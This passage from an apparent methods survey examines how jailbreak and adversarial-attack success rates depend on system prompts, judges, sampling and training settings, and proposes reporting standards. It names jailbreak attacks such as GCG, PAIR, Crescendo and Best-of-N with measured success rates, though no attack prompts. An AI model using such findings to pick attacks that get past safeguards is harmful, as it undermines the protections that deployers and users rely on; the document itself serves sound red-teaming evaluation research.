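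Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on the open model Vicuna-7B. An attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five in the second test, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

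Feng and colleagues offer a way to convert a success rate from n tries to a larger number N:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If many do, α is small and the success rate rises slowly with extra tries. For example, two attacks might both succeed on 60% of requests after 100 tries. After 1,000 tries, the first would reach about 75% if its α is 0.2, and the second would reach about 84% if its α is 0.4.

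Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. This is far more accurate than any correction for the training settings of an image model. However, estimating α requires the number of successes on each request, and the estimate applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and request list. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published rates often can't be corrected afterwards because researchers haven't logged their data in enough detail.

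### System prompts and other settings

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under several set-ups a researcher might reasonably choose. They counted a request as a success if the attack worked at any step.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference, with a system prompt | 77% |
| Default chat template from a popular library | 85% |
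| Model weights stored at 8-bit precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Changing the chat template, the layout that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, shifted the attack success rate by 8 points. Removing the system prompt shifted it by 30. The attack and trained weights were the same throughout, and few papers would describe either as a change of target model.

Success rates also depend on the attack's own settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack on Mistral-7B with three system prompt templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They object to the practice of comparing a new jailbreak with a single configuration of an older one, and propose that papers report how much the success rate varies across configurations.

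### How judges change the result

A judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different even if it is equally accurate on both. Let α now stand for the true success rate. The expected measured rate is then

measured rate = (share of harmful responses flagged) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The table shows this example for 100 responses per system, 50 of them harmful.

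| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful responses from system A and wrongly flags more harmless responses from system B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so researchers need to check the judge separately on each model and each attack.

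Response length may cause judging errors of this kind. *HarmBench*, which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, found that measured success fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, because extra text at the end of a harmful response rarely makes it harmless. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that changes such as a different response style raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

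Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a language-model judge.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. The attack that used less common languages had the highest average success rate (96.0%) when any response without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success, and the lowest (2.7%) when a language model judged the responses. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain none of the listed phrases, so the first method counts them as successes.

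Repeated sampling makes a false alarm more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 39.5% of the time. An attack that never worked could therefore have a measured success rate of almost 40%.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four judges against more than 6,000 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But the set contained only responses that a fifth judge had flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. A judge's accuracy over all responses is therefore probably higher.

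The problem is still serious because flagged responses determine the success rate. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. An attack with a measured rate of 90% and a precision of 0.3 would drop to 27%, while one with a measured rate of 60% and a precision of 0.7 would drop only to 42%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured rate but the lowest corrected one. The correction assumes that each success is based on a single flagged response. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request to make it more likely that at least one is harmful.

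### Randomness in the attack and the judge

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, measured how much success rates vary when the attack and the models stay the same. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two judges and five random seeds. They then varied the temperatures of the target and the judge, and how many harmful verdicts in a row a prompt needed to count as a success.

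Requiring ten harmful verdicts in the final scoring instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-shot scoring overstates success by that amount. This is true if success means a prompt works reliably, but a single try gives an unbiased estimate of how often a prompt works on average. The table shows how much three ways of counting success differ for the same prompt.

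| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 89% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 35% |

The final success rate also depended on how many harmful verdicts in a row the attack required before accepting a prompt during its search. Raising this number from one to ten increased the final success rate by 12 to 30 points when final scoring also used ten verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues call this setting the generation budget, but raising it makes the test for each candidate stricter. An attack like Best-of-N then needs more attempts to find a prompt that passes, and the prompts it finds are more reliable.

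The judge's temperature had the largest effect. At a temperature of 0, one verdict and ten verdicts gave identical success rates, so the judge's randomness had caused the whole drop. Raising it to 1 reduced the ten-verdict rate by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%. (The paper's summary describes the 54 points as an inflation of the single-shot rate, which doesn't match the detailed result.)

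Several settings changed the rates without changing the order of the attacks:

- The number of verdicts in the final scoring left PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.
- The target's temperature during scoring moved rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.
- The random seed moved most rates by at most 20 points, although one Best-of-N configuration varied by 50.

Monteuuis and colleagues therefore consider it optional to report the target's temperature. That advice suits their metric, which gives higher scores to prompts that work every time. It would be wrong for a paper that counts an attack as successful if any one of many tries works, since temperature had a large effect on that measure in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment.

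Their minimum disclosure list has three items for every attack and a fourth for Best-of-N:

- the number of harmful verdicts in a row that a prompt needs during the search
- the number it needs in the final scoring
- the judge's temperature in the final scoring
- for Best-of-N, the judge's temperature during the search.

The list covers only randomness, so a full report also needs details such as the system prompt. The evidence for the list is also limited. The main text describes an evaluation set of only ten requests, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are for 1,000. Both judges come from the same model family, and no target was a closed model.

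### What a limited number of trials can establish

Many jailbreak studies use 50 to 500 requests, which leaves a wide margin of error. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%.

Small samples are even less informative when failures are rare. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and they sometimes report that it never did. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if each of n independent prompts has probability p of producing harm, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n.

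| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set, that is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or one prompt in 174. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a 90% chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries. To keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if the true harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

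Comparing two systems takes many more prompts. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance of detecting that drop is 22.6%.

These figures assume independent prompts, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would give about as much information as 274 independent prompts. When an expert adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous response, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

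The unit of counting can also be unclear in a published figure. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 states that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

An attack with a high success rate isn't necessarily a good test of safety. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to resist it. If the attack instead succeeds on 85% of safe models, a safe model is only 1.5 times as likely to resist it, so its failure is weaker evidence of safety. Kaur therefore asks testers to measure an attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe before drawing conclusions from its failure.

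### Where the parallel with image models ends

Testing another kernel size or optimiser on an image classifier requires training another network, so a grid of 48 combinations takes 48 trained networks. A grid of the same size for an open chat model needs only one set of weights, because anyone can change the temperature, system prompt or response limit and run both attacks again. Researchers can also apply a new judge to saved responses without querying the model. Changing the model's safety training, however, does require more training.

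Companies update or withdraw closed models without notice, which is one reason Schwinn and colleagues left them out of their study. Two papers that name the same product may report attacks on different models, and if the earlier version no longer exists, nobody can run the second paper's attack on it. A company may also put filters around a closed model without describing them, so a change in the success rate could come from a filter instead of the model.

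Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a closed model's responses repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that temperature. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closest substitute for shared weights is to run both attacks over the same few days, on the same dated version of the model, and to save every response.

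## What to report so that others can compare

Saved responses and trained weights help other researchers only if the authors release them and explain how they produced the result. Several groups have proposed what a paper should report, and some conferences now require some of those details.

### Existing proposals

Burkard and Lagesse ended their LeNet study by asking other researchers to use models with the same kernel size, pooling size, dropout and optimiser when comparing attacks or defences. They also proposed their own MNIST settings as a standard base model.

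The paper's list leaves out stride, which had the largest effect in its own results. The paper also defines the standard model only by a set of hyperparameter values. Because it doesn't give the learning rate or the padding, two groups that followed it could still train different target models.

Tekwani and Parmar (2022), in *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness*, repeated this advice almost point for point and reported no new measurements. They added that authors should state every hyperparameter and compare models only under the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits.

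Carlini and colleagues ask for the source code and the exact trained model behind the published figures, because results on another model may differ. A written description is a poor substitute, as they mention an earlier study of published defences in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

They also ask authors to report:

- accuracy on unaltered inputs
- every attack setting and how the authors chose it
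- a curve of success against budget that continues until the attack always succeeds
- success on each input across all the attacks.

The last item matters because different attacks can fool a model on different images. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them, with 20 in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 60 images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

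Carlini and colleagues say that authors who quote an older defence should give the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured for it. If a later attack cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, they should quote 80%. Authors should also state whether they adapted each attack to the defence. In 2018, Carlini wrote that the most common comparison in the literature was between one defence's result under fixed attacks and another's under adapted attacks.

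The checklist that Carlini and colleagues wrote for defence papers has no item on training the target more than once. They also warn against following it blindly, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) review 183 papers on defences against backdoor attacks and discuss tuning and repeated runs. They argue that a fair comparison requires either running every method on its default settings or giving every method the same tuning effort. They used defaults in their own tests of 15 defences and acknowledge that this probably underestimated several of them.

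They also ask for the mean and spread over several runs. When they repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy on unaltered images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. A single run with typical accuracy may therefore still have an unusual attack success rate.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its 2026 paper checklist to report their hyperparameters and type of optimiser, and how they chose them. It also asks them to state which source of variation any error bars represent, since a bare "±" could refer to variation from training runs or from the choice of images.

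In its *Reproducibility* guidelines for 2026, IJCAI asks authors to report all final hyperparameters, the number and range of values they tried, and the rule they used to choose among them. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* from 2023 has similar items and adds the number of runs behind each result, measures of variation and statistical tests.

The table shows how far four of these proposals cover the items that matter most for comparing attacks.

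| Item | Carlini and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | NeurIPS | IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | No, but the model itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained weights | Yes | No | One option | No |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How authors chose settings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with range |
| Equal tuning for rival methods | No | Yes | No | No |
| Variation between runs | No | Yes | Error bars | No |
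| Success on each input | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pixel scale | No | No | No | No |

An author could answer every question on the NeurIPS checklist truthfully and still compare a tuned attack with untuned ones. A general checklist can't include every detail of a specialised field, and a careful author might report the pixel scale under a broader item.

These checklists also have limited force. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but accepts "no" as an answer if the authors justify it. IJCAI doesn't expect authors to submit its form, and reviewers may not use missing code as a key reason for rejection.

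Some security conferences are stricter about artifacts, meaning the code, data and models behind a paper. USENIX Security 2026 rejects even conditionally accepted papers if the authors don't share their artifacts and have no satisfactory reason for withholding them. A committee checks that everything the authors promised is publicly available. ACM CCS 2026 requires an appendix listing the artifacts needed to evaluate the paper, including models and configuration files. IEEE S&P 2026 strongly encourages sharing but doesn't require it.

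### How often authors comply

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on adversarial examples report these items. The closest evidence comes from two reviews of neighbouring fields.

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) covers 231 studies of defences that use generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that train against each other. Of these, 192 (83%) reported hyperparameters, 127 (55%) named their software, 16 (7%) released code, and two released model files. A reader could look up settings for most of the studies but run a new attack on the original trained model for at most two.

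Abad and colleagues found source code for about 80% of the 183 papers they reviewed. Nearly all of those papers came from nine leading conferences, which may partly explain why the share is higher than in the other review. But only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported accuracy on unaltered inputs, and about 5% of all papers reported running times. The two reviews differ too much for us to predict the figures for attack papers from them.

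Checklist answers can leave out a lot of detail. The checklist in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) has "yes" for reproducibility, with a note that the paper gives both the training hyperparameters and the attack parameters. The checklist in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) has "yes" for the number of runs but only "partial" for the range of hyperparameter values tried.

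*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes an item-by-item response to the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The response has no entry for releasing code and trained models, although Carlini and colleagues list failing to release them among the most serious flaws.

Releasing an artifact doesn't guarantee that others can use it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that a public artifact may be incomplete or may not run. USC ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* describes a 2026 study of security artifacts that had earned a badge for reproduced results. The researchers found significant room to make even these artifacts easier to reuse.

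### A reporting table

The table below combines these proposals with the sources of error from earlier sections. Readers need the first group of items to understand what a reported number means. The second group lets another team reproduce the number, and the third supports later analysis.

| Purpose | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpret** | Distance measure, budget, goal, access and definition of success | Each can change the figure for the same attack and model |
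| | Pixel scale | L2 distances are 255 times as large on a scale of 0 to 255 as on 0 to 1 |
| | Data set, number of inputs and how the authors chose them | Some inputs are much easier to attack |
| | Target's architecture, type of training and accuracy on unaltered inputs | Identifies the target and reveals ordinary errors |
| | Success rate beside any mean distance | The mean leaves out failed attempts |
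| | Amount of tuning for each attack | Untuned rivals look weaker than they are |
| | Number of training runs and the spread between them | A small gap may be due to chance |
| **Reproduce** | Trained weights, or the exact version of public ones | Retraining gives a different model |
| | All training settings, including padding, learning rate and stopping rule | Others can train more targets of the same kind |
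| | Attack's loss, optimiser, step size, steps, restarts, query limit and any surrogate | An attack's name doesn't determine its settings |
| | Code, with library versions | Defaults and errors differ between libraries |
| | List of exact inputs, with any resizing or rounding | Another attack can run on the same images |
| | Random seeds | Others can repeat the same random choices |
| **Analyse** | Result for each input, attack and network | Allows paired comparisons |
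| | Range of settings tried, number of trials and selection rule | Shows how thorough the search was |
| | Success against budget and number of steps | Shows whether the ranking depends on either |
| | Computing time and hardware | Shows what the result cost |
| | The adversarial examples | Others can apply a new distance measure |

For a language model, the definition of success also covers the judge and the number of tries.

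Results for each input take little space. For an attack that searches for the smallest change, a file of 1,000 rows can hold the distance for every image in a typical test. That file lets a reader calculate the mean, median and success rate at any budget. With the same file for a second attack on the same images, the reader can also calculate how often each attack found the smaller change.

### A weak report and a full one

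The numbers in this example are invented. A weak report of a result might read:

> Attack A outperforms attack B on MNIST, with an average distortion of 1.42 compared with 1.45.

The sentence would read the same if the figure for B came from another paper, with a different network and different images. It also doesn't give the distance measure, and a reader can't judge whether a gap of 0.03 is larger than chance. A full report of the same result might read:

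> Attack A needed a mean L2 change of 1.42 and attack B needed 1.45, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Both were untargeted white-box attacks, and both succeeded on every image. The targets were five LeNet networks with identical settings and different random starts. Each had 5×5 kernels, a stride of 1, 2×2 max pooling, ReLU, no dropout, and ordinary training using SGD with momentum. Their accuracy on unaltered images was between 98.9% and 99.1%. Both attacks ran on the first 1,000 test images that all five networks classified correctly, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. Each attack had 32 tuning trials on 100 other images. The standard deviation between networks was 0.03 for A and 0.04 for B. On the same network, B needed 0.03 more change on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.04). The archive contains the weights, code, remaining settings and distance for each image.

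The full report shows that A's advantage is small (about 2%) but consistent across the five networks, and that this finding covers only one kind of target. Anyone with a third attack can download the networks and add a directly comparable result.

### Objections to reporting standards

Disclosing a confounder doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that the target models in two papers were trained differently still doesn't know which attack is stronger and can't reliably correct for the difference.

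Released weights solve more of the problem than written descriptions do, because anyone can then run one paper's attack on the other's model, but someone still has to run it. In *Position Paper Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that efforts to evaluate artifacts have improved their availability and quality but have not yet increased reuse. They propose artifacts that run on public research infrastructure and that other teams can extend. An attack benchmark of this kind could keep the target models online and let each new paper add its attack.

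**Authors may tune their attacks to a standard target.** If every paper reports results on the same MNIST network, an attack could do well there and poorly elsewhere. Abad and colleagues found a similar problem with a backdoor defence called PDB, which kept accuracy on unaltered MNIST images near 99% and held the attack success rate below 10%, but failed completely on ImageNet.

A standard target is still useful because it makes results easier to compare across papers. To limit overfitting to that target, authors can add a second one with a different architecture or type of training, and fix their tuning procedure before they test on it. If an attack then leads only on the standard target, there is much weaker evidence that it is better in general.

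**Some authors can't release their weights**, for example because the training data is private or a company owns the model. USENIX allows for this, but according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, authors must justify the omission when they submit the paper. If the reviewers find the reason insufficient, the authors must share the artifact or face rejection.

NeurIPS accepts other ways to verify a result, such as access to a hosted model. If the hosted model returns only predictions, other researchers can run query attacks on it but not white-box attacks. Authors with a private target can run the main rival attacks on it and release the results for each input. They can also repeat the comparison on a small public model, so that readers can check at least one result in full.

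Small groups don't have enough computing time for large experiments. The 2,798 successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. The whole project used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Requiring a test of this size from every paper would exclude many researchers.

Authors can fill in most of the reporting table without extra experiments, because they already have the settings, the weights and the result for each input. The main extra work is tuning the rival attacks and training the target more than once. A small group can limit both by using one or two public models, but its conclusion will be narrower.

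Abad and colleagues also suggest a public list of baseline results, so that authors don't have to repeat old experiments. For attacks, the list would have to specify the trained model, the inputs and the scoring rule. If a new paper copied a baseline figure but tested its own attack on another model, the difference in models would confound the comparison.

### If authors can report only a few items

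The most valuable things to release are the trained weights and the code that loads them. Together they preserve the effect of every training setting, including unreported ones, so another team can attack the model without knowing which optimiser produced it.

Next, a paper should report its scoring rule, pixel scale and exact list of inputs, which another team needs to score its own attack in the same way. It should then report how much tuning each attack received, which nobody can work out from the model weights.

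Authors who can't release weights should run the rival attacks on their own model and describe that model as fully as they can. If space is short, they should prioritise the settings that have had large effects in experiments: the type of training, stride, pooling, kernel size, input dropout, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay.
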